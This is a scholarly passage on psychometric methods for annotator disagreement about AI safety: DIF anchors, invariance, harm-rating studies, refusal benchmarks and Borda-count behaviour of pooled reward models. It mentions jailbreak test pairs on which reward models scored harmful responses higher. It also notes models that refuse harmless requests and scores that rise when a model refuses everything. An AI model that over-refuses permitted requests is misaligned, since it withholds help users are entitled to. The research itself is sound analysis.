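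A common alternative is to compare people who have the same total score, as in the method Holland and Thayer described in 1988. For preferences, the total would be the number of times an annotator chose the safer response. This uses the whole set of comparisons as the anchor, which gives wrong results if many of them show DIF. Suppose the groups care equally about safety and the first four comparisons show DIF. Members of group B would need to care more about safety than members of group A to reach the same total. Among annotators with the same total, those in group B would therefore choose the safer response more often in the fifth comparison, and the only fair comparison would look biased.

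### Assuming that most comparisons are fair

Without a trusted anchor, the developer can assume that few comparisons are odd. In the example, this favours the explanation in which group B cares less, because only one γ is then different from zero. Counting non-zero terms is awkward with real data, where estimates are almost never exactly zero, so Chen and colleagues minimise the sum of the absolute values instead. If group B's weights are k lower, that sum is

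4·|k − 1| + |k|.

The sum is 4 when k = 0, 2.5 when k = ½, and reaches its minimum of 1 when k = 1. When all the safety gaps are equal, the minimum is at the median of the group differences. The minimal-L1 condition is the assumption that the true parameters have the smallest such sum. The L1 norm is the sum of absolute values.

Requiring the DIF terms to average zero instead gives k = 0.8 and a small DIF term for every comparison. A bell-curve prior that favours small DIF terms gives the same result because it penalises their squares. Wallin and Huang stress that the responses alone don't justify any of these assumptions.

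With equal safety gaps, the minimal-L1 condition holds whenever more than half of the comparisons are free of DIF. With unequal gaps, Chen and colleagues' sufficient condition is that the DIF-free share exceeds ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the ratio of the largest gap to the smallest. That threshold is two-thirds when ρ is 2 and 91% when ρ is 10. The minimal-L1 condition can also hold with a smaller share, especially if DIF raises group B's log-odds in some comparisons and lowers them in others. For example, with DIF terms of 0, 1, 2, −1 and −3, only one comparison is free of DIF, but the median is still zero.

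*Statistical Inference for Covariate-Adjusted and Interpretable Generalized Factor Model* (Ouyang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) extends the condition to several latent factors and several recorded traits, such as gender and country. Groups can then differ on average in safety, brevity and any other factor, and each difference can be mistaken for DIF. The extended condition requires that, for every way of combining the factors, the total size of the loadings on unaffected items exceeds the net loading on affected items after effects in opposite directions have cancelled.

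Rotating the latent axes leaves the DIF terms unchanged, so a developer could use this method to find comparisons that groups read differently without knowing which axis is safety. The developer would still need a way to choose the axes to tell whether the groups differ in safety or in something else. Ouyang and colleagues use a standard convention that makes the factors uncorrelated but doesn't give the axes any human meaning.

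Sparsity is a reasonable assumption for exams, because professionals write the questions and most questions turn out to be fair. It is less reasonable for preference data. Suppose that in the first four comparisons the safer response is a flat refusal, while in the fifth it answers the question and adds a warning. If people in group B find refusals insulting but care about safety as much as anyone, the first four comparisons are the ones with DIF, but the minimal-L1 condition would assign DIF to the fifth instead. If all five safer responses were refusals, the groups would differ by 1 on every comparison, and the choices would show no sign of DIF. Wallin and Huang list widespread DIF in one direction as an unresolved problem for methods without anchors.

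### When the data choose their own anchors

Many procedures select anchors by testing each item against the others, dropping those that look odd, and repeating until the set stops changing. This can be circular. If the developer starts with all five comparisons as anchors, the average difference is 0.8 and the fifth comparison stands out most. After dropping it, the remaining four show exactly the same difference, and the developer concludes that group B cares less about safety. If the developer starts with only the fifth comparison, the other four look odd, the anchor never changes, and the groups seem to care equally. Both searches converge, which is why Wallin and Huang warn that convergence does not show that the anchors are fair.

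Zeileis calls anchor selection a "chicken or the egg" dilemma. In the Innsbruck exam, an automatic procedure chose question 12 as the anchor, which gave much the same results as using question 10. This agreement is reassuring mainly because there was already an independent reason to trust question 10.

Selecting anchors from the data also makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow, because they don't account for the chance that the wrong anchors were selected. Chen and colleagues avoid this by fitting the model with an arbitrary temporary anchor, which doesn't affect the result, and then shifting the estimates to satisfy the minimal-L1 condition. They simulate sampling errors to get confidence intervals, which are valid only if the minimal-L1 condition is true. In the example with the refusals, the intervals would narrow around the wrong answer as the number of annotators grew.

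The developer may not know which groups to compare either. People who find refusals insulting may not share a country or a language. *DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) estimates hidden groups and odd items together, again assuming that the odd items are few. But finding hidden groups isn't by itself evidence of DIF. Wallin and Huang show that groups that differ only in the trait can't be distinguished from a single population with an unusual trait distribution.

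### Which conclusions need which kind of equality

Measurement invariance means that a set of items works the same way in every group. Researchers usually test it in stages, each adding a requirement.

| Level | What must be the same in every group | What a developer can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which comparisons depend on which factors | The general pattern of disagreement |
| Metric | Also the loadings, such as ΔS_m | How much weights vary within each group, and how they relate to other traits |
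| Scalar | Also the intercepts, so that γ_gm = 0 | Average weights |

Non-uniform differential item functioning (DIF) violates metric invariance, and uniform DIF violates scalar invariance. Full scalar invariance is rare, but partial invariance is enough to compare group averages if some trustworthy anchor items have the same loadings and intercepts across groups.

The level of invariance a developer needs depends on what "common" means. If it means that a disagreement recurs in every group, the developer needs configural or metric invariance. Moran and Krishnan define a shared factor as one that affects the same variables in every group, which is configural invariance. De Vito and colleagues also give shared factors the same loadings in every group, which is metric invariance. Neither approach covers averages.

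The claim that everyone gives safety the same weight, or at least a positive one, requires anchors that satisfy scalar invariance. In the five-comparison example, a member of group B can have a weight of 0.5 under one explanation and −0.5 under the other. The average reward requires no invariance, but it includes people's misreadings along with their values. No level of invariance can show that a factor matches the human concept of safety, because all the groups might misread the comparisons in the same way.

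*Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (Zheng, 2026) gives an example from political science. American surveys measure authoritarianism by asking which qualities people prefer in children, such as independence or respect for elders. Black respondents score higher than White respondents, even though they also tend to hold more egalitarian political views. This may be because some people choose "respect for elders" out of family norms rather than a belief in hierarchy.

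Zheng tested invariance in four surveys. Requiring equal loadings did not significantly worsen the model's fit in any of them, but requiring equal thresholds, which serve as intercepts here, worsened it in all four. So the questions seemed to relate to the same trait in both groups, but people in different groups with the same level of the trait gave different answers. After correcting for this with anchors, Zheng still found higher authoritarianism among Black respondents in three surveys.

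The estimate of this remaining difference is not very reliable. The anchors were questions on other subjects, such as whether people enjoy complex thinking, and an item that barely depends on a trait gives little information about a group's average on that trait. The anchors also failed the test of equal thresholds in three of the four surveys. In Zheng's simulations, the method came close to the true difference, but the anchors there were designed to measure the trait and work identically in both groups. A developer who used harmless comparisons to anchor a safety scale would have worse anchors than those in the simulations.

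### Strict raters and pairwise choices

Some annotators are simply stricter than others. The many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, has a separate term for this. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, applied it to 50,070 social media comments and 11,143 annotators. The annotators answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. The model is

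log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k,

where p_k is the probability that annotator j gives comment n the rating k on question i. The score θ_n measures how hateful the comment is, δ_i how much hatefulness the question requires, and τ_k how hard it is to move up to rating k from the one below. The annotator's severity is α_j. Despite its name, a high severity means that the person is slow to call a comment hateful.

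Each annotator rated 26 comments, including six from a reference set, in a design that linked the annotators on one scale. Kennedy and colleagues point out that annotators need not agree under this model. Two people with very different severities should rate the same comment differently, and the model can adjust for that as long as each person is consistent.

A constant severity disappears altogether in a pairwise choice. Suppose an annotator judges the hatefulness of two comments as θ₁ − α_j and θ₂ − α_j, and the log-odds of calling the first more hateful equal the difference. Then

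(θ₁ − α_j) − (θ₂ − α_j) = θ₁ − θ₂.

Now suppose the annotator also has a particular reaction to each comment, μ_j1 and μ_j2, which adds to the severity. The log-odds become

θ₁ − θ₂ − (μ_j1 − μ_j2).

The reactions cancel only if they are equal. Otherwise, the term −(μ_j1 − μ_j2) remains, and if members of a group share these reactions, it is the group's γ for that comparison.

The same holds for safety. An annotator who considers every answer about medicine two points less safe than others do will make the same choices as them, because both responses answer the same prompt and so lose the same two points. But if the annotator is strict only about responses that state a dose, and just one of the two does, the strictness affects the choice. Carelessness also affects it, because it multiplies the difference between the scores instead of lowering both by the same amount. If a dataset derives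 its comparisons from ratings, a very strict annotator may give both responses the lowest rating, which leaves a tie.

Item-specific differences can be common. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used nine language models as raters on the hate speech data. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from human ratings, so that the models were measured on the human scale. All nine models marked comments as hateful more readily than the median human did, a difference that would cancel in a pairwise choice.

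Other differences would affect comparisons. Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of a model and a group that a comment could target, and 82 of these 126 terms were significant. All nine models marked comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than their overall severity predicted, and they generally marked comments about gay people as hateful less readily. If a model had to choose the more hateful of two comments, one about Muslims and one about gay people, these tendencies would affect its choice. The raters were language models, so the results don't show how large such effects are among people.

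Differences on individual items can also disappear in summary results. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the judgements of experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs of responses. The two pools chose opposite winners in 9.2% of cases in the MultiPref dataset and 8.5% in MT-Bench, yet both ranked the language models in the same order. A developer who checked only the rankings would conclude that the choice of annotators made no difference, but reward models are trained on the individual labels.

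These reversals may not all be DIF. Two experts who judged the same MultiPref item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so many of the reversals could be due to chance. To isolate a group difference, we would need to know how often two panels of experts reverse each other's verdicts.

### Different readings of "helpful"

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that some disagreement between annotators comes from the wording of the question. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable, so they would be judging different qualities. The paper calls this measurement non-invariance and distinguishes it from a difference in preferences.

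Suppose a user writes that their dog has died of kidney failure and asks whether they missed the signs. One response lists the early symptoms, and the other offers comfort. Jonas takes "helpful" to mean informative and picks the list, while Keiko takes it to mean supportive and picks the other response. Both might still agree that a grieving owner should receive the comforting response.

Repeating the question would not reveal the problem, because Jonas and Keiko would each give the same answer again. The paper's experiments measure how consistently people rate similar or identical material, so by its own argument they can't show how common different readings are. The paper recommends DIF analysis, factor analysis across groups, and interviews in which annotators explain how they understood the criteria.

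The statistical methods can detect that groups differ, but they may not show whether the groups read "helpful" differently or value different things, because a consistent misreading has the same mathematical form as a taste. If an analyst assumes that all the comparisons measure one trait called helpfulness, Jonas's and Keiko's groups will show DIF wherever information and comfort conflict. If the analyst allows two factors, the DIF can disappear, leaving one group with a large weight on information and the other with a large weight on comfort. Wallin and Huang describe the general problem that leaving out a relevant dimension can produce apparent DIF.

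The paper considers the objection that a richer statistical model, with terms for annotators and items, could account for such irregularities. Terms like γ_gm can make the predictions fit, but a better fit doesn't determine how the developer should respond to the disagreement. Personalisation may be appropriate if the disagreement reflects values, but the developer should rewrite the question if annotators read it differently.

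A more direct test is to ask Jonas and Keiko which of the two responses the assistant should have sent. If they agree, they differed only in how they read "helpful". If they still disagree, they more likely differ in values, although they may also read "should" differently, and interviews would help rule that out. Asking which response contains more information or is more comforting would reveal little, because they should agree on both whatever the source of their disagreement.

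Groups may also read the word "safe" differently. One might take it to mean that a response won't lead to injury, and another that it won't offend anyone. Even if both groups cared equally about injury and offence, their answers to "Which response is safer?" could produce two separate factors. A developer who then personalised safety for each group would be adapting the system to two readings of a word. Clearer instructions might have revealed that the groups shared a concern.

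## Do people agree on what is unsafe, and is safety one dimension?

Ratings of harm can test the assumption that everyone sees the same safety score, S(x,y), because they capture an annotator's view of S separately from how much safety the annotator would give up for a more useful answer. Someone might rate a request for lock-picking instructions 60 out of 100 for harm and still prefer a chatbot that answers it.

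### Ratings of 150 borderline requests

In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to rate the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. The annotators had to imagine that an AI assistant would answer each request helpfully and accurately. A question about the weather in Seattle defined 0, and a question about how to traffic children across borders defined 100.

To get requests that people would disagree about, the researchers took 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark and had a language model write 11 versions of each, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. They then used an algorithm to choose 150 of the resulting 62,612 prompts, with a target of 64% from the middle three levels of harm and 2% from the two extremes.

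Annotators agreed most on the clear cases. Three obviously harmful prompts, added as a check, had an average rating of 92, and three obviously harmless ones averaged 6.6. Annotators disagreed most between levels 0.4 and 0.8 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 1. One of the most divisive prompts asked which objects the academic literature mentions most often in cases of self-harm.

Li and colleagues then fitted regressions to see what predicted the ratings. R² is the share of the variance in ratings that a regression explains.

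| Predictors | R² |
|---|---|
| Features of the prompt, such as the type of harm | 0.273 |
| Traits of the annotator | 0.0232 |
| Traits and their interactions with one another | 0.0686 |
| Prompt features, traits and trait-by-prompt interactions | about 0.30 |

Annotators gave higher ratings to prompts involving crime, self-harm or harm to children, and lower ratings to those involving psychological or social harm. Annotators who used social media more or had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones.

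R² depends heavily on which prompts are in the dataset, so it doesn't establish that the content of a request matters about 12 times as much as who is judging it, or that people share a concept of harm. Suppose the same annotators had rated only prompts like the six checks, half of them harmful and half harmless, with a standard deviation of 20 points around the two averages. The variance between the two kinds of prompt would be about 1,820 and the variance within them 400, so the prompts would explain 82% of the total variance. Since the researchers chose prompts to provoke disagreement, 0.273 probably understates how far people agree about requests in general.

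The figure for traits probably understates how much people differ, because it covers only the traits the researchers measured. In another test, they gave the language model GPT-4.1 one annotator's ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 19.6 points, compared with 25.4 when it saw the crowd's average ratings instead. People therefore differ in ways that their own earlier ratings can predict. Some of this may come from how each person uses the scale, since a model could do better just by learning that someone rarely gives ratings above 70.

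Even a much higher R² for prompts would not isolate safety, because it would also reflect anything else annotators agree on, such as disapproval of crime itself.

### Small interactions between people and prompts

If two groups read certain items differently, their ratings should differ on those items in particular. Li and colleagues found 21 significant interactions broadly like this, in which an annotator's trait changed the effect of a prompt feature. Five involved harm to children, one of the harms that raised ratings most. It raised them more among White, straight and liberal annotators than among others.

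The interactions were very small, with coefficients between 0.015 and 0.036 in absolute value. All the variables were standardised, so a coefficient of 0.034 means that when the trait and the prompt feature are each one standard deviation above average, the interaction adds 0.034 standard deviations to the rating. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 30 points, that would be about one point. With about 800 possible pairs of traits and features, some of the weaker interactions may be due to chance.

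Differential item functioning (DIF) would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. White annotators might read the prompts about children differently, or they might read them the same way but consider harm to children worse. The scale's upper limit can also create an interaction. Suppose Lena rates every borderline prompt 20 points higher than Marco. If Marco gives a prompt about child abuse 90, Lena can't go above 100, so the gap shrinks to 10 even though their attitudes to child abuse are no closer than their attitudes to anything else.

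These regressions did not match annotators on overall strictness or use anchor prompts, as a DIF test would. Each person also rated each prompt only once, so we cannot tell a stable reaction to a particular prompt from a momentary one.

### Disagreement within groups

Other studies also find differences between demographic groups, but people within each group disagree a great deal. For DICES, the best-known dataset, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) had 123 people in the United States judge 350 conversations in which a user tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They excluded 19 raters for careless work. The remaining 104 had each judged every conversation, whereas most annotation projects use three to five people per item.

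Which group agrees most depends on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, but White raters had the largest share choosing their group's most popular answer. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a companion study, used Bayesian models to estimate the effects of combinations of traits. For some combinations, the estimated effect was highly uncertain, with an interval from −3.8 to 3.1.

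The DICES safety label combines several different concerns. Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy such as promoting a brand. A single "yes" was enough to label the whole conversation unsafe. Two raters with identical views on physical danger could therefore give opposite labels if only one of them objected to a political remark.

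Experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% it was the reverse. Most of this disagreement could arise because experts are stricter, which would not affect a pairwise choice. But strictness alone would never lead experts to call a conversation safe when the crowd called it unsafe, so the 4% must come from noise or a different view of what is unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from error and poor task design.

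*Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups (2024)* reports that perceived harm differed significantly between age groups and between ethnic groups. But average reliability within demographic groups was only 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement would therefore remain even if each group had its own safety score.

The instructions given to raters also affect their harm ratings. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), an experiment with 104 participants, those asked to draw on their own lived experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the rest. Their ratings were higher for 25 of the 30 items. They may have noticed harms they would otherwise have missed, or they may have guessed the researchers wanted higher ratings. According to the paper, the data fit both explanations.

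### Training models on one group's ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether differences between groups' ratings are large enough to affect a model trained on them. Its 1,095 participants, in the United States and Germany, each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses from a language model without safety training.

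Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, while politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings. Conservatives rated the responses 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they presumably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating rather than points on the scale.

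The researchers then trained seven language models on each group's ratings separately, using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Another language model scored the results. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Emotional awareness was 0.049 higher with liberals' ratings than with conservatives', and 0.046 higher with White participants' ratings than with Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to no training, about seven times the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

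Conservative and Black participants rated the original responses as more emotionally aware, but the models trained on their ratings were less emotionally aware. General leniency could explain this, since training changes a model less when raters are satisfied with most of its responses. Leniency cancels out when raters choose directly between two responses, but it may not when researchers build the pairs from ratings of single responses, as they did here. The results show that the choice of raters affects a model's behaviour, but not whether the groups differ in their values or in their standards for a high rating.

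Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating of each response | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rating per response, chosen at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

They conclude that disagreement carries useful information, because keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because averaging hides who disagreed with whom but worked about as well as keeping every rating. Averaging also did much better than using a single rating per response, as one would expect if it helped mainly by reducing noise. Requiring full agreement may have done poorly largely because it left too little data. Raters differed on about 85% of the 1,761 responses,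 so only about 260 would remain. All five figures measure how far toxicity fell as rated by one language model, not how well the trained models reflected what the participants wanted.

### The missing test

None of these studies tests human safety ratings for DIF or measurement invariance, and no published study appears to do so. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It examines whether a group's scores rise with the severity of a violation and whether those scores distinguish violations from harmless items. Because true severity is unobservable, it uses the verdicts of trained raters or of the rest of the crowd as a proxy.

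This separates a group that uses only the ends of the scale from one that doesn't respond to severity at all. But its model assumes that each rater's perceived severity depends only on an item's true severity and never falls as true severity rises, so all raters would rank the items in the same order, apart from ties. DIF can violate that assumption, for instance if people in one country find a joke about religion worse than a joke about drinking and people in another find it milder. Mishra and colleagues avoid assuming a common scale for all raters, so their measures aren't designed to find individual items that groups read differently.

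DICES has too few raters to detect most individual cases of DIF, although it seems suitable for a proper DIF test in that everyone rated the same conversations. Its four largest racial and ethnic groups have only 21 to 25 raters each. If about half of the raters call a conversation unsafe, the shares in two of these groups would have to differ by roughly 30 percentage points to be significant, even before correcting for 350 separate tests. Between women and men, the threshold would be about 20 points. The dataset could still reveal a few extreme items or a pattern across many similar ones.

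### Tests with AI models as respondents

Existing psychometric studies of safety test AI models, not people. They treat prompts as exam questions, safe responses as correct answers, and a model's tendency to respond safely as its ability. If one factor explains the results, models that behave safely on one kind of prompt also do so on the others. These studies can provide evidence on whether "safety" is one property or several, but they can't show what people value.

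*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the tendency to refuse harmful requests is a single property, using the results of 81 models on 398 prompts from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark. Half of the prompts directly request something harmful, a quarter place the request in a longer scenario, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text.

The researchers hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest. Their best one-factor model gave the actual outcomes a geometric mean probability of 72%. A model with three factors, one for each type of prompt, reached 77% and beat the one-factor model in all five random splits of the data. Using seven factors, one for each topic, was not meaningfully better than using three. One factor is clearly too few, but the data don't determine the right number.

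Copyright accounts for much of the separation. The factors for direct requests and scenarios correlated at 0.79 with each other, but at only 0.45 and 0.60 with the copyright factor. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether a model has memorised it. Without the copyright prompts, two factors still predicted better than one, but by only about one percentage point on the same measure.

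Their DIF results illustrate how a missing factor can be mistaken for a difference between groups. They compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. When they matched models on a single refusal score, 13 prompts seemed to work differently for the two developers, but only one did when they used a separate score for each type of prompt. This drop isn't conclusive, because the separate scores come from the same prompts they were testing and can hide real differences between the developers.

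Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, reach the opposite conclusion about dimensions. They gave models 315 benchmark prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, each in 10 languages, and found that the first factor had 7.4 times the variance of the second. They conclude that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. On a second benchmark the ratio was 3.3, barely above their threshold of 3. The 61 respondents were also far from independent, because they included the same models at several randomness settings.

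Their model of DIF is close to the one for groups of annotators. The log-odds that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L are

α_i·[(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)].

Here θ_j is the model's general safety and δ_jL is its adjustment for the language. β_i is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ_L is the language's general difficulty, and α_i is how sharply the prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones. τ_iL is the DIF term, the prompt's extra difficulty in that language. As in the five-comparison example, the data alone can't separate a general difference (here γ_L) from DIF. The researchers chose as anchors the 40 prompts that seemed to differ least between languages, and assumed that most of the other DIF terms were close to zero. Both choices rely on most prompts being fair.

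Translation errors caused some of the DIF. One translation rendered "hot-wire a car" as "warm a car", and another rendered "roofie a drink" as "steal a drink". But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variance in τ. Native speakers reviewed 30 accurately translated prompts with extreme τ values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as an American slur or a reference to Social Security numbers. Human annotators working in different languages would see the same faulty translations and unfamiliar references.

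### Three factors in eight benchmarks

The broadest study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), covers more than refusals. It tested 192 models on eight benchmarks, and 134 had results complete enough for a factor analysis. One factor explained 47% of the variance in benchmark scores, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. Capabilities seem much more unified. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variance across ten capability benchmarks and 156 models.

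Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call their three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Refusal strictness has benchmarks of harmful requests at one end and a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful at the other. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with correlations of about 0.7 in absolute value. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. A developer who averaged the eight scores would be combining scores that don't rise and fall together, and could raise the average by making a model refuse more of everything.

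The third factor is less convincing. It rests on two benchmarks, one of direct harmful requests and one about health. Only these two of the eight score responses by text matching, so the factor may reflect the scoring method rather than a kind of harm. One statistical criterion also supported two factors instead of three, and the researchers say they can't decide between the two options. They chose the axes with a standard rotation method and describe the factor names as summaries of the pattern rather than validated concepts.

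Studies may disagree about the number of dimensions because they count different behaviours as safety. Zhang and colleagues found roughly one factor, but they counted refusal as the safe response to every prompt, although a language model rated 14% of the prompts as benign or mostly harmless. HarmBench adds copyright, and the eight benchmarks add truthfulness and needless refusals, all of which can vary separately. Whether safety is one dimension therefore depends on what counts as safety, and the answer for AI models need not hold for people. Developers often train a model to refuse many kinds of request at once, which could make those refusals correlate, but nothing similar makes a person who worries about dangerous medical advice also worry about copyright.

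The respondents also have to differ for a factor to appear. Stewart and colleagues had planned to study four datasets, but on three of them the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%. Almost every model refused almost every request, so there was too little variation to analyse. The six check prompts in PluriHarms would cause the same problem in a factor analysis of people, because the annotators differed little about them.

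## What does a single reward model learn from a mixed crowd?

Most developers fit one pooled reward model rather than estimating each annotator's weights or searching for latent factors. If the annotators want different things, no single set of scores can match everyone's choices, so the fitted scores are a compromise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that the pooled model ranks responses by their Borda count, an old voting rule.

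### Scores as vote counts

A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the responses in the dataset. Its comparison with itself counts as a half.

The proof needs only a little calculus. Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons, samples all pairs equally often and lets every response have its own score. At the best fit, the slope of the training objective is zero for every score, which means that for every response y,

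Σ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ P(y preferred to y′),

where both sums run over all responses y′. The right side is y's Borda count times the number of responses, and the left side is the same quantity as the model predicts it. The left side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The equation is older than language models: Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace it to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry themselves.

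Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses, here called Bold, Mild and Plain. Everyone always picks the response they like more. Forty percent of people dislike Bold and 10% dislike Mild, and everyone who dislikes Mild also dislikes Bold.

| Response | Reward | Average reward | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
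| Mild | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Plain | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

Bold has the highest average reward, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But 90% of people prefer Mild to Plain, which gives Mild the highest Borda count, so the pooled model ranks Mild first. The fitted scores imply that 46% of people prefer Bold to Mild, but 60% do.

Borda counting ignores how much people care. A response's count is its average percentile in people's own rankings, so most people's 10 points for Bold have no more effect than 4 points would. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot for college applicants, most of them from well-off families. The well-off applicants would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, although the information matters a great deal to a minority. A chatbot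 could likewise learn to omit a warning that protects a few people from serious harm but mildly annoys everyone else.

A single reward model ranks responses by their average reward across people if people's deviations from that average are independent between responses and have the same distribution for each response. This condition is doubtful when some responses are risky, because people tend to disagree more about borderline requests than harmless ones.

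The count also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Suppose the developer adds two paraphrases of Mild, and people are evenly split between the three versions. Bold's count becomes 0.58 and Mild's 0.56, so Bold ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce near-duplicates like these, and they describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others.

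How the labels are prepared can also change which response ranks first. Some developers replace the individual choices on each pair with the majority's choice, and the model then ranks responses by how many pairwise majorities they win. Bold wins two, Mild one and Plain none, so Bold ranks first. Using DPO instead of a reward model doesn't avoid the problem, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes, because DPO implicitly fits the same kind of reward difference.

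### Mixing helpfulness with harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, to test how pooling affects safety. Annotators judged about half of its comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They used these models to score 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. Each pair contained one safe and one harmful response.

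| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful response in a quarter of the pairs.

The researchers had to alter the data to create this conflict. In the original dataset, most of the harmlessness comparisons involve prompts written to provoke harmful behaviour, so a pooled model could infer the criterion from the prompt. They had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. The result shows how pooling performs when two criteria apply to the same prompts, but it probably overstates the problem in the original data.

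They also trained models that give each response a range of possible scores, which is wide when the labels conflict. In one version, ranking responses by the bottom of the range instead of the average reduced the share of harmful preferences from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. But the width of the range measures disagreement of any kind. If a crowd were split over brevity, very short answers would also get a wide range, and this method would penalise them as if they were dangerous.

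### A penalty larger than any taste

Lin and Brown identify a condition under which the pooled model always ranks safe behaviour first. They study agents such as simulated robots, so their annotators compare trajectories, which are sequences of L states and actions, instead of responses. A user of type z gives action a in state s the reward

r_user(s,a,z) + r_share(s,a).

The first term contains the user's own goals. For every type of user, the second term is −K if the action is unsafe in that state and 0 otherwise.

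Let M be the largest absolute value that r_user can take. Over L steps, a user's own goals contribute between −L·M and L·M. A safe trajectory therefore totals at least −L·M. An unsafe trajectory contains at least one penalty of K, so it totals at most L·M − K. If K is greater than 2·L·M, every safe trajectory scores higher than every unsafe one for every user. With 16 steps and rewards between −1 and 1, K has to exceed 32.

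If everyone prefers one trajectory to another, the pooled model also scores the first one higher, because its scores follow the Borda count. Anyone who prefers the second trajectory to some third one must also prefer the first to the third, so the first does at least as well against every third trajectory. It also wins the direct comparison with the second, so its Borda count is higher.

This last step requires scoring every trajectory independently, which a real reward model can't do. Suppose a reward model can score responses only by how detailed they are. Everyone prefers a thorough safe answer (detail 10) to a refusal (detail 0), and prefers the refusal to a brief dangerous hint (detail 1). The thorough answer wins both of its comparisons by a wide margin in detail, so the best fit rewards detail and scores the dangerous hint above the refusal, even though everyone prefers the refusal.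 Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and colleagues that such reversals can occur with linear rewards under a broad class of training objectives, and later work extends it to richer models. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy found a way to reweight the Bradley–Terry objective so that the learned reward respects unanimous preferences again.

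The condition on K is more restrictive because it assumes that no amount of usefulness could make up for one unsafe action. People's choices between chatbot responses don't fit that assumption. In the blood thinner example, Ana cares about safety but picks the safer response only 5% of the time, while Ben picks it 73% of the time and Chloe 88%. If the three contribute equal amounts of data, the safer response wins 55% of the comparisons and gets the higher pooled score. If Ana contributes half of the data, it wins 43% and gets the lower score. The ranking therefore depends on who supplied the labels, even though the shared concern for safety is the same in both cases.

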